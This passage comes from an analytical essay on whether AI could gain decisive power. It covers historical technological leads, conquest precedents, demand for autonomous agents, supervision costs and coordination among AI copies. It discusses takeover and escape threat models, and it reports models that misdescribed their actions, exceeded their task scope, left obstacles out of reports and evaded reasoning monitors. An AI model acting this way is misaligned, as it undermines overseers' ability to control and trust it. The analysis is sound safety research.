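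Governments and companies are already making some of the effort that Davidson thinks a leader would need. The United States has tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies through data centres elsewhere in Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, published in November 2026. American AI companies have also made distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one) harder. The article suggests that China's lag of three to six months could grow to about nine, but this is a press estimate, and nobody has yet measured such a change.

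The effort has no agreed target. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States needs to be and getting no clear answer from anyone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible" so that they have room to slow down. Such a lead would also bring a bloc closer to the position Davidson describes.

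### Whether copying would keep up with faster progress

Since 2023, open-weight developers have stayed within months of the leaders without catching up. This is good evidence that leads are short at today's pace of research. But if the leader's research became ten times as fast, followers who were four months behind would have to cut their lag to about 12 days to keep the capability gap from growing.

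Copying might speed up that much if followers had good AI, since working out how a product was made should be easier than inventing it. But followers would be using older AI than the leader, and some steps depend on people, shipping or construction, which AI research would not automatically speed up. A company whose researchers were mostly AI would also employ fewer people who could leak its methods or take them to a competitor. However, the leading company's nearest rivals are much closer behind it than open-weight developers are, and may automate their own research at nearly the same time.

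Sytsma points out that followers can close the gap in capability without closing the gap in infrastructure, because downloading a model doesn't provide the chips to run it. A country with a hundredth of the leader's computing power could run only about a hundredth as many copies of the same system. Such a country might still do a lot of damage. According to Epoch AI, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

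A lead may also fade because the leader runs out of things to discover. Followers a few months behind will then soon reach the same limit. Davidson accepts that a country would eventually lose its technological lead this way, but thinks it could first use the lead to take resources that nobody owns, such as energy in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90% of world output that also claimed 90% of the energy available in space would stay dominant after others matched its technology. Claiming space would create a new advantage, rather than preserve an existing one, only if a country with, say, 60% of world output could claim nearly everything there, and Davidson leaves open whether it could.

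### From a country's lead to an AI system's lead

In both Davidson's argument and Sytsma's model, people control the growing economy. A company's lead would resemble an AI system's more than a country's would, because a company is better coordinated than a country and can refuse sales that help its rivals. Davidson thinks it unlikely, though surprisingly plausible, that one company could outgrow the world. The company would need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more than half of the world's productive physical capital, which he values at about $400 trillion. If it started with $1 trillion of equipment and had nine months before rivals caught up, its equipment would have to double every month to reach $512 trillion. He estimated that the equipment would double about once a year, so nine doublings would take about nine years. He later added that faster doubling is more plausible if an intelligence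 explosion in software comes first. The company would also have to keep its government from intervening throughout.

An AI system would also have to direct the leader's computers, factories and money for its own purposes while their owners tried to keep control. A country's lead can grow while hundreds of companies use AI for competing purposes, and then no single system would have the country's whole economy behind it. Davidson's condition about coordination applies here too. If the AI systems in a country with 90% of world output serve different owners, an AI trying to use that output against people would first have to prevail over the country's government and its other AI systems.

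AI systems also become obsolete quickly. The United States could lead for ten years while its companies replaced their best model every few months, so the leading system in January might be behind by summer. AI systems could hold the lead for longer only if each one prevented its replacement or had successors that shared its aims.

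## How often past technological and economic leads proved decisive

States and companies have often led the world in an important technology, but none has gone on to rule the world. People who expect AI to be an exception are therefore predicting something unprecedented. The prediction affects policy now. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn that expecting the first state with AGI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage could drive an all-out race. How much history counts against that expectation depends on what "decisive" means and which cases belong in the comparison.

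### Three meanings of "decisive"

A lead might bring world domination, regional conquest, or lasting economic primacy. Regional conquest has been common in history, and some groups of countries have stayed richer than the rest for centuries. World domination, which the strategic claim requires, has never happened.

If conquering one region helps a state conquer the next, we need to explain why no empire has ever ruled the world. A commenter raised this question after a short talk by Kokotajlo, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*. Kokotajlo replied that conquest usually does make a state stronger, but that distance and language make a large empire harder to run, and its people have less reason to stick together once their enemies are weak and far away. Another commenter roughly estimated that large premodern empires rarely grew much beyond 60 million people. The Mongol Empire reached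 about 110 million and split within a generation. These limits come from human communication and loyalty, so they might not apply to AI in the same way.

### Gaps between the first and second holder

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* compares six technologies that both superpowers wanted for military or symbolic reasons.

| Technology | First | Second | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
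| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

The 36-month gap for the fusion bomb fits a Soviet test of November 1955 better than the 1953 device, which got most of its energy from fission. The average gap is about 26 months and the median is 20. Leading in one technology did not guarantee leading in the next, since the Soviet Union was second with both bombs but then first into space. Spying, published research and knowing that the thing could be done often helped the follower.

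Bostrom uses these gaps to work out whether two AI projects would make the transition to superintelligence at the same time. If the transition takes days or weeks, the first project will probably finish before the second begins. If it takes decades, several projects will go through it at once. If it takes an intermediate length of time, the result depends on when progress speeds up. Suppose the transition takes a year, with most of the gain in the last three months, and the leader starts six months ahead. The leader then finishes three months before its rival reaches the fast part. The leading American AI companies are at most two months apart, which is a shorter gap than all but one in the table.

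A long lead does not always bring much power either. China may have begun making silk around 3000 BC, and it executed anyone who revealed the method. The Romans paid high prices for silk but never learned to make it, and Byzantium did not begin production until AD 522. China's monopoly lasted far longer than any lead in the table, but it gave China no control over Rome.

Bostrom also mentions a case that resembles AI more closely because it required no factories. British government cryptographers knew two of the main ideas of public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, several years before academics discovered them in 1976 and 1978. An organisation can evidently keep an important algorithm secret for years. But Britain gained no great power from this secret, and an algorithm is harder to keep secret when a company sells a product that uses it.

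### The American nuclear monopoly

*The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, predicts that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage, "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 to August 1949, but it did not come to dominate the world. Historians can point to limits on both what it was able to do and what it was willing to do.

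*The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a book chapter on the US nuclear monopoly, describes how little nuclear force the United States had at first. It had 2 bombs in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Until mid-1948, only about 30 to 35 bombers could carry them, and these needed foreign bases to reach Soviet targets. A team of 39 people took nearly two days to assemble one bomb. When General Curtis LeMay took over the bomber force in late 1948, he ordered a practice attack in which no crew hit its target. In 303 runs, the typical miss was about three kilometres, too far for a Hiroshima-sized bomb to be effective.

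Even the people planning a war didn't know how few atomic bombs the United States had. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans*, one plan called for dropping 196 atomic bombs on 20 Soviet cities when the stockpile held nine.

The Soviet army had about 175 divisions, while the Western powers could muster only about ten to defend Europe in March 1949. American analysts estimated that the Soviet Union could overrun the continent in two to six months. Some of these estimates exaggerated Soviet strength, but probably not by enough to change the outcome. American planners did not think atomic bombs alone would win the war, so they expected to retreat, bomb the Soviet Union slowly from a distance, and raise a large army for a counter-attack.

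Bostrom gives more weight to the American nuclear monopoly. He thinks the United States may have had a decisive military advantage, or could have obtained one by building bombs as fast as possible and threatening to destroy any rival's nuclear programme. Some prominent people wanted something like this, including John von Neumann and the philosopher Bertrand Russell. Gentile finds that the idea of preventive war was widespread after 1945 but conflicted with a strong American ideal of never striking first, so leaders tended to discuss it indirectly.

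The US government instead tried to negotiate. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, an international agency would have controlled nuclear technology, and no great power could have vetoed the punishment of a state that broke the rules. Stalin rejected the plan because the Soviet Union and its allies could easily have been outvoted.

The shortage of bombs seems enough to explain why the United States did not exploit its nuclear monopoly in the first three years, and moral restraint matters more for the period after that. By June 1950 the United States had nearly 300 bombs and more than 260 aircraft that could deliver them, but the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb ten months earlier. Building a usable force from the invention took so long that most of it arrived after the monopoly ended.

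The nuclear monopoly gave the United States some influence. The Soviet Union withdrew its troops from Iran in 1946 and dropped its demands over the Turkish Straits. It blockaded Berlin in 1948 despite the American bombs, but accepted defeat when an airlift got around the blockade. The chapter attributes this caution partly to fear of nuclear attack, though it acknowledges that there is little direct evidence of how Soviet leaders weighed that danger in their decisions about Berlin.

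In her reading group on Bostrom's book, Grace added that even if the United States could have dominated the world this way, a small group within it would have found it hard to do so. The scientists who built the bomb were controlled by the army, which answered to an elected government. An AI company or an AI system would face a similar obstacle unless it could escape its own government's control.

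### Britain's industrial lead

Britain industrialised first and tried to stop others from copying it. It banned skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricted exports of machinery until 1843. People evaded these restrictions. In 1789 Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, left for the United States, where he rebuilt the spinning machines largely from memory. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated that Britain still made about 23% of the world's manufactured goods in 1880 but less than 19% by 1900, when the United States made about 24%.

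Sytsma attributes the loss of Britain's industrial lead, and of America's later lead in semiconductors, to diffusion, imitation and diminishing returns. The British case is a fairly close parallel to AI, because industrial machinery was useful in many sectors and also produced better weapons. Britain's lead lasted for several decades, much longer than any current lead in AI.

Britain's industrial lead only partly explains how it acquired the largest empire in history, which at its height held about a quarter of the world's land and people. The East India Company had conquered much of India by 1818, when British industry was still young, and the empire reached its greatest extent after the First World War, when the United States and Germany had overtaken Britain in manufacturing. Steam-powered gunboats helped Britain defeat China in the war of 1839–42, but Britain had no comparable advantage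 over France, Germany or the United States once they had industrialised.

The answer changes if "decisive" means lasting economic primacy and the lead belongs to a group of countries. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) describes how industrialising nations pulled away from the rest of the world, and discusses whether AI could cause a second such divergence. The first lasted for generations and gave industrial countries power over much of Africa and Asia, but those countries remained divided and fought each other in two world wars.

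In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) expect that if AI spreads through economies gradually, rivals could develop and adopt it too, and would probably keep rough military parity with the leader. They think a decisive military advantage would require a very rapid leap in capability, large enough to undermine other states' nuclear deterrents.

### The Spanish and Portuguese conquests

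The sixteenth-century expeditions of Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso are the best historical evidence that a small force can gain control of a much larger society. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) uses them to argue that an AI would not need to be stronger than the rest of the world combined to take over.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. He took the Aztec emperor hostage and lost control of the capital, Tenochtitlan, but captured it in 1521. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca Empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, seized its emperor at a meeting, and gave orders through him. Afonso de Albuquerque captured a series of ports around the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers.

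Kokotajlo thinks the conquistadors' technology was better than their opponents', but not overwhelmingly so. Early guns were slow to reload, and many of Cortés's men exchanged their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour. Kokotajlo believes the conquistadors also had an advantage in strategy and diplomacy, probably because they had more experience of meeting unfamiliar peoples. They succeeded although they knew little about the places they were invading and often fought among themselves. He infers that an AI might likewise prevail with a modest advantage, gaining allies with each victory.

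#### Allies and disease

Those allies did most of the fighting. By Kokotajlo's own figures, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors at the final assault on Tenochtitlan, so roughly 1% of his army or less was Spanish. Many of the local warriors came from peoples who resented Aztec rule and had their own reasons to fight. Calling this a war between Mexican states, in which the Spaniards secured the largest gains for themselves, may be as accurate as calling it a conquest by 500 men.

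Kokotajlo accepts the importance of allies and thinks it helps his argument, because an AI could also work through people, for instance by advising one side in a war, and end up in charge afterwards. The parallel is reasonable, but it makes the AI's success depend less on technology and more on politics. The population would have to be divided, and the people who thought they were using the AI would need to have no effective way to get rid of it afterwards.

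Matthew Barnett, commenting on the essay, objected that disease was the main cause. Smallpox reached the Inca Empire before Pizarro did and killed the emperor and his heir, which led to a civil war. Barnett cites an estimate that smallpox killed 60% to 90% of the population within a few years. He also pointed out that Europeans conquered most of Africa only in the late nineteenth century, when quinine protected them against malaria.

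Kokotajlo replied that disease did not help Albuquerque, and that even a society that had lost 90% of its people would greatly outnumber its attackers. If a small force could defeat a society 10,000 times its size without the help of disease, it could also defeat one 1,000 times its size. Barnett objected that a society that has lost most of its people and leaders may be unable to organise any defence.

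The timing gives each of them some support. Cortés had already captured the emperor and won over the Tlaxcalans, his most important allies, before smallpox struck central Mexico in 1520, so disease can't explain his early success. But the epidemic did come before he took the city. Kokotajlo at first said that such conquests happen "in times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew that qualification after reading three long histories. He still says he is not a historian and that these cases prove nothing about AI.

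Gardiner notes in *The Aztec Empire*, an article in a student history journal, that Spanish writers presented the conquest as a just war to legitimize it. Their accounts are poor evidence of how clever the conquerors were or why local people joined them.

#### Sharman's challenge

In *Empires of the Weak* (2019), the political scientist J. C. Sharman disputes the long-standing theory that constant warfare in Europe produced better guns and larger, better-drilled armies, which then conquered much of the world. He argues that the forces Europeans sent overseas in this period were small, often belonged to companies or private adventurers, and looked little like the armies in the theory. He gives much more weight to local allies, disease in the Americas, and the great Asian land empires' lack of interest in controlling the sea. Europeans could therefore hold ports and trade routes without threatening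 what those empires valued most.

When Europeans challenged a strong Asian power directly, they often lost. The English East India Company fought the Mughal Empire in the 1680s and had to pay to recover its trading rights. In 1662 the Chinese commander Koxinga drove the Dutch East India Company out of Taiwan. Albuquerque failed to take Aden in 1513, so the Portuguese never fully closed the Red Sea route to other merchants.

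If Sharman is right, the conquests are weak evidence that a modest lead in military technology brings control over much larger societies. They may still support Kokotajlo's more political claim that a small group can exploit other people's conflicts. All three conquests were also regional. Spain took a lot of silver from the Americas but failed to dominate Europe, where its rivals had similar weapons and knew its methods.

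### Turning the cases into a probability

A common way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened is Laplace's rule of succession, named after the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If an outcome has occurred *s* times in *n* cases, the rule gives the chance that it will occur next time as

(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

If an outcome has not occurred in any of n past cases, Laplace's rule of succession gives it a probability of 1 ÷ (n + 2) in the next case. The rule assumes that the cases are comparable and that, before any are observed, every underlying frequency between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

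| Outcome | Cases counted | Successes | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| World domination | Bostrom's 6 technology races | 0 | 1/8, or 12.5% |
| World domination | 2 economic revolutions, agricultural and industrial | 0 | 1/4, or 25% |
| Regional conquest | Cortés and Pizarro | 2 | 3/4, or 75% |
| Regional conquest | Cortés, Pizarro and 6 to 12 failed expeditions | 2 | 30% to 19% |

The first two rows use different but defensible reference classes. The technology races resemble competition between states over AI. The two revolutions fit Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI, which compares AI's effects to those of the revolutions. The second estimate is twice as high only because it uses fewer cases. The rule gives 50% with no cases, so an estimate from two cases mostly reflects the starting assumption.

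The first estimate is not much more reliable. All six races were between the same two countries within about thirty years, and both had nuclear weapons after 1949, which made later leads less likely to be decisive. The estimate becomes 1/3 if the whole rivalry is counted as one case, and 1% if the cases are instead 98 important military inventions, none of which gave its first holder control of the world.

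Reclassifying one of the six races could also double the estimate. The strategic claim is about what an actor *could* do, so if Bostrom is right that the United States could have used its nuclear monopoly to dominate the world, that case counts as a success and the estimate rises from 12.5% (1/8) to 25% (2/8). A different standard starting assumption, which gives more weight to frequencies near 0 and 1, would lower the original estimate to about 7%.

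The last two rows show how selecting cases because they succeeded raises the estimate. When asked about failures, Kokotajlo guessed that six to twelve other parties had wandered around the Americas, found little, and died of starvation or something similar. Including them lowers the estimate from 75% to between 19% and 30%. But most of them never met an empire they could conquer, so they are better evidence about the chance that an expedition succeeds than about the chance that a small force defeats an empire once it finds one.

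These numbers are too sensitive to support a precise estimate, but they make it hard to claim that a technological lead normally results in domination. They also give little reason for a probability far below 1%.

### Whether AI is a different kind of lead

People who expect AI to be decisive can reply that none of these leads involved a technology that could improve itself, copy itself, or replace the people a conqueror needs. Each difference would remove a cause of past failures, but each also depends on further premises that need their own support.

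Once steam engine designs had spread, British engineers had no great advantage over foreign ones, because the engines did not help design better engines. An AI developer might stay ahead of imitators by using its AI to design the next one. This requires premises 1 to 3, which cover automated research and a growing lead.

Cortés could not produce more Spaniards, so he depended on allies who might have changed sides. The American air force had to train crews and build bombs one at a time. Copying addresses both limits, because a developer needs only spare computers to add another copy of an AI. If the AI acts for itself, this advantage depends on premise 5, since copies that pursue different aims would be no more dependable than human allies.

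Replacing people with AI would matter most after a victory, when a conqueror has to police and govern. Bostrom argues that the parts of an AI system need not have preferences of their own, so a rival may find no disgruntled staff to bribe. He also thinks an AI might accept risks that states avoid. Few governments, for example, would gamble all their territory on a 10% chance of expanding it tenfold. Such an AI might lack the moral and political restraint that partly explains American behaviour after 1945, but this would not have made up for the shortage of American bombs.

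An AI that replaced soldiers and officials would have to work for long periods without direction (premise 4), act in the physical world (premise 6), and turn economic resources into political and military power (premise 7). Kokotajlo's version, in which AI advises a human faction, requires less of the AI because people still do the fighting. It depends mainly on premise 6, with humans acting as the AI's proxies, and on the adviser keeping its position after its side has won.

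The historical rate still matters for anyone unsure whether these premises hold. For illustration, suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that AI is different in the ways that matter, and that a lead would then be decisive 70% of the time. Otherwise they use a historical rate of 5%. Their overall estimate is

0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.245

or about 25%. Doubling the historical rate to 10% raises this to 28%, while doubling the chance that AI is different raises it to 44%. With numbers like these, further argument about how to count past cases would change the answer much less than better evidence about the premises.

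## Whether economic demand favours AI that acts alone for long periods

Employers have reason to want AI that can finish a long job without help, because they have to pay the people who help it. Some writers therefore expect ordinary commerce to make premise 4, that AI systems will be long-horizon agents, come true. Demand favours much of what the premise describes, but it gives much less support to lasting goals, which an AI acting for itself would need most.

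### Long tasks, little supervision and lasting goals

The term "long-horizon agent" combines three properties: completing long tasks, working with little supervision, and having goals that last beyond the task. A system can have one without the others. An AI that translates a 900-page manual while an editor approves every page does a long task under close supervision. A fraud filter blocks card payments without human approval, but each decision takes a fraction of a second. Software that keeps a website running has a goal with no end date, though the most complex thing it does may be restarting a server.

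| Property | What buyers want | What an AI acting for itself would need |
|---|---|---|
| Long tasks | Projects that they can't split into short, independent jobs | Plans that may take months or years |
| Little supervision | Less checking, when checks cost more than the errors they prevent | Freedom from supervision, or the ability to evade it |
| Lasting goals | Standing jobs that they can change or cancel | Aims that survive an owner's attempt to cancel them |

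Buyers already pay for AI to do ongoing jobs. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) identified agents that monitor computer systems and agents that trade cryptocurrency for profit among the most autonomous uses, although Anthropic can't tell whether the trades were real. But nobody wants a trading agent that keeps trading after its owner has told it to stop. Demand therefore gives developers no direct reason to build AI that keeps its aims against its owner's wishes, and if such aims appear, they will probably be a side effect. Demand more directly supports the gradual handover of control, which doesn't require AI to have such aims, only that people stop supervising it.

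### Why markets may favour agents

Karnofsky once suggested that advanced AI could be a "tool" that works like Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and displays the best one but leaves the driving to the user. An agent would carry out the best-scoring action itself. Gwern replies in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools would lose to agents in any competitive market because agents would be faster and more intelligent.

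The argument about speed relies on Amdahl's law, the rule that speeding up one step of a process can save at most the time that step takes. Suppose an AI takes an hour to prepare a decision and a person takes another hour to approve it. Removing the person would make the process twice as fast. If the AI becomes ten times faster, the total time falls only from 120 minutes to 66. Removing the person would then make the process eleven times as fast. As the AI gets faster, the person's approval takes up a larger share of the total time, and a buyer may accept somewhat worse decisions to avoid the wait.

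The person may also stop improving the decisions, as happened in chess contests between teams that each paired a human with a program. According to Gwern, by about 2007 teams increasingly won because the opposing human had made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square.

Gwern argues that being able to act can make a system more intelligent, because it can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem, and when to look something up. Similarly, trials that statisticians can stop as soon as the result is clear often need only a fraction of the usual number of participants. An agent can also choose to only answer questions, so Gwern infers that a well-trained agent can match any tool and will sometimes do better.

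This shows that some freedom to act improves performance, but choosing training examples or deciding how long to compute is a small action within a task and requires no goal beyond it. The comparison also leaves out the harm an agent might do, such as deleting a customer database it could have left alone. Gwern accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters, and the risk of many systems failing together could slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

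Yudkowsky and Soares also make the economic argument. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website for their book, says AI companies are trying to make their systems act as agents because it makes business sense and customers want it. They add that training AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven, whether or not its developers intend this. If they are right, lasting goals could follow from demand for the other two properties.

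### Drexler's bounded services

The main alternative comes from Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler observed that people who study superintelligence usually imagine a single rational agent, a concept that began as an idealised model of human decision-makers. He proposed "comprehensive AI services" instead. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Drexler expected some services to be agents, but he denied that agents are "a natural or necessary engine of progress" (quoted on the EA Forum).

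For example, a drug company might use one service to propose molecules, another to plan laboratory tests, and others to analyse the results and draft the application to regulators. Each would stop when it finished its task. Together they could do many years of work, although none would plan beyond its own part.

A person or a planning service still has to decide what happens next. A person would become the slow step as the services get faster, which is Gwern's point about speed. If a planning service can give orders to the others, the whole system may behave like a long-horizon agent. As a safeguard, the company could still set the planner a budget and an end date and decide each time whether to renew them, but competition would give it a reason to make the renewals automatic.

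AI companies also train large general models and adapt them to many uses, rather than building a separate system for each task. A model that answers questions can therefore often run as an agent once a developer gives it tools and an instruction to continue. Companies can still offer limited services, but the limits then depend more on what users permit than on what the model can do. Some users will want few limits. For example, an instruction to earn as much money as possible has no natural end, and a user who wants to get rich has little reason to set one.

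### When checking is worth its cost

How much supervision a buyer wants depends on what it costs and what it prevents. Let *e* be the chance that an AI makes an error in one step of a job, *L* the cost of an error that nobody catches, *d* the share of errors that a check catches, and *c* the cost of a check. Checking the step saves money if

e × d × L > c

Suppose checking each step of a job costs $5 and catches 80% of errors, and each missed error costs $500 to fix. Checking then saves money on average if the AI makes errors in more than 1.25% of steps.

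| Reliability of each step | Expected errors in 200 steps | Expected cost with no checks | Expected cost with every step checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | $5,000 | $2,000 |
| 99% | 2 | $1,000 | $1,200 |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | $100 | $1,020 |

The buyer should stop checking every step once the AI is 98.75% reliable on each one, because it is then cheaper to fix mistakes afterwards. The work will usually still contain errors, since even at 99% the AI has only about a 13% chance of completing all 200 steps without one.

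When errors cost more, checking remains worthwhile even for a more reliable AI. If one mistake could cost $1 million, a $5 check is worth making unless the AI errs less than once in 160,000 steps. As AI becomes more reliable, buyers should therefore first stop checking actions where mistakes are inexpensive and reversible, and continue much longer to check those where mistakes are costly and irreversible. An AI trying to gain power would probably need to take some actions that buyers check for longer, such as moving large sums of money or giving itself access to a weapons system.

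This gives limited protection, because *L* is only the buyer's own loss. If an error costs the buyer $500 and everyone else $1 million, the buyer stops checking far too early for everyone else. Laws that make buyers pay for damage to others would correct some of this, but they couldn't be enforced after a catastrophe that destroyed the courts. Checkers may also get worse at catching errors as errors become rare and they lose practice. This lowers *d*, which makes each check less worthwhile to the buyer even though more errors get through.

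### What time horizons measure

The best-measured part of the premise is whether AI can do long tasks at all. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR timed human experts on a set of tasks and then estimated each AI's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. METR later estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at nearly five hours.

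A 50% success rate is rarely good enough for unsupervised work. Suppose the odds of success halve whenever a task becomes twice as long. An AI that completes half of five-hour tasks, and so has a 50% horizon of five hours, would then have an 80% horizon of 75 minutes and a 99% horizon of only about three minutes. If horizons double every seven months and the curve keeps its shape, its successors will complete 80% of five-hour tasks after 14 months and 99% after nearly four years. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the 50% and 80% horizons follow very similar trends. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one accurately would take many more tasks, including very short ones.

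Buyers may not need 99% reliability on every task, because failures are spread unevenly across tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company that learned which tasks were in the first group could let the AI do those unsupervised long before its average success rate looked good enough.

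The most recent values are the least reliable. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. If an AI completes most of even the longest tasks, the fitted curve reaches a 50% success rate at a task length beyond the data, and a small change in the fit can change the estimate a lot. METR had already re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a larger set of tasks, and in March it corrected a mistake in its method.

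A 16-hour horizon describes how difficult a task is, measured by how long it takes people, not how long an AI works alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times come from skilled people who are new to the project, and someone who already knew it would often be quicker. Most of the tasks are in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole.

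METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. A lot of paid work, such as processing a million insurance claims, can be divided in this way and needs only a short time horizon. Buyers will pay extra for long horizons mainly in work like debugging a large program, where each fix reveals the next problem.

### How much autonomy people give agents

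Anthropic's study gives some idea of how customers use the AI ability already available to them. In early 2026, Claude Code, the company's programming agent, worked for a median of about 45 seconds before stopping. Only the longest stretches of work had grown much. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January, and then fell somewhat. The rise was smooth, without jumps when new models came out, which suggests that users' trust and ambition mattered as well as the models' ability.

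Anthropic concludes that people give agents less freedom than the agents could handle. The company acknowledges that comparing 45 minutes of work with a five-hour horizon exaggerates the gap. The horizon is the time a person would need for the task, so an agent five times as fast would finish in one hour, which is not much longer than the longest stretches people already allow. The median stretch is much further below what agents can do, but many of those jobs may just be small.

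Users also change how they supervise. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have replaced approving every step with watching and stepping in when something looks wrong, which takes less effort. Some of the difference may arise because people who distrust the agent stop using it before they reach 750 sessions.

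Anthropic also looked at nearly a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. People appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. These figures fit the cost calculation quite well, since buyers can tolerate missing errors that cost them little. Less reassuringly, people were involved in 87% of the simplest actions but only 67% of the most complex ones, probably because approving every step is impractical when there are hundreds. Anthropic's own model classified the actions, often without seeing what happened before or after them. Nearly half were in software engineering, where mistakes are unusually easy to undo.

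Demand for agents of this kind is strong. Anthropic reported in a later analysis that Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, and that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with signs of agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. But agents still depend heavily on people, even at OpenAI and Anthropic, where staff often have to step in and code waits for human review. When review limits output, a company gains little from producing more work, so it has a strong incentive to automate the review too.

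### The model OpenAI withheld

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that could complete demanding tasks from start to finish with less human help than earlier models. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model sometimes described its actions inaccurately and tended to exceed the scope of its tasks without checking back. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, which relays the Wall Street Journal's account, adds that the model sometimes tried to use outside tools and services even when this might have been unsafe.

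Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from getting lazy when it meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than its predecessor but worse at staying within its limits. Customers want a model that keeps working and stays within its limits, so demand for autonomy can conflict with demand for control even when nobody is thinking about catastrophe.

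OpenAI's standard for releasing models has not been constant. Earlier in 2026 it released GPT-5.6 even though its own tests found that the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended. It then described GPT-6 Astra as better at staying within its authorised scope, and GPT-6.1 would have reversed some of that progress. By September, OpenAI was also under intense scrutiny after several incidents in which its models had reached outside systems. GPT-6.1 was cancelled by a seller under pressure, which doesn't show that customers would have refused it.

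After a short delay, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, which it presents as its most capable model for complex professional projects. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had also resumed training its most capable systems after cutting off their internet access. According to the summary of OpenAI's safety report in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests of agent work. However, it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, and in some tests it was better at evading systems that monitor its reasoning. Both changes make supervision harder, because someone who no longer checks each step has to rely on reports and monitoring.

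In these accounts, models exceeded their permission while trying to finish a job, but none kept pursuing a goal after the job was over. The difference between these two behaviours matters less as jobs get longer. If developers reward models for overcoming obstacles, a model might come to treat a missing permission, or an attempt to stop it, as another obstacle. This would usually do little damage in a ten-minute task, but an AI running a company's operations for a year could resist its owner for most of that time without having any goal beyond the one it was given.

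## Whether many copies of an AI would act together

An AI that resisted its owner for a year would still be one system facing a company's staff, its other software and the police. Premise 5 is that copies act together. A hundred million copies that pursued one aim, rather than each serving a different customer, could be a force the size of a country.

As a crude simplification, suppose each copy of an AI pushes equally hard for or against some outcome, such as a law that lets AI systems own property. If every copy picks its side at random, the two sides nearly cancel. The typical surplus on one side is about the square root of the number of copies, so 100 million copies have only about as much effect as 10,000 that all agree. If 51% of them favor the same side, the surplus is 2 million. A slight common tendency therefore matters far more than chance agreement, and copies of one model are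 likely to have common tendencies because they run on the same trained parameters, or weights.

### Three kinds of coordination

The main arguments rely on different kinds of joint action by AI systems. In assigned cooperation, people tell AI systems to work together, as when a company has one agent write code and another test it. In spontaneous cooperation, systems with separate tasks help each other without being asked. A lasting common purpose is an aim that copies share against people's wishes, regardless of who owns each copy, and keep after their tasks end.

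| Argument | Coordination it needs |
|---|---|
| A company automates its research | Assigned cooperation |
| A government or company seizes power with obedient AI | Assigned cooperation |
| People gradually hand control to AI | None, since the AIs can compete |
| One AI escapes and copies itself | A lasting common purpose among its own copies |
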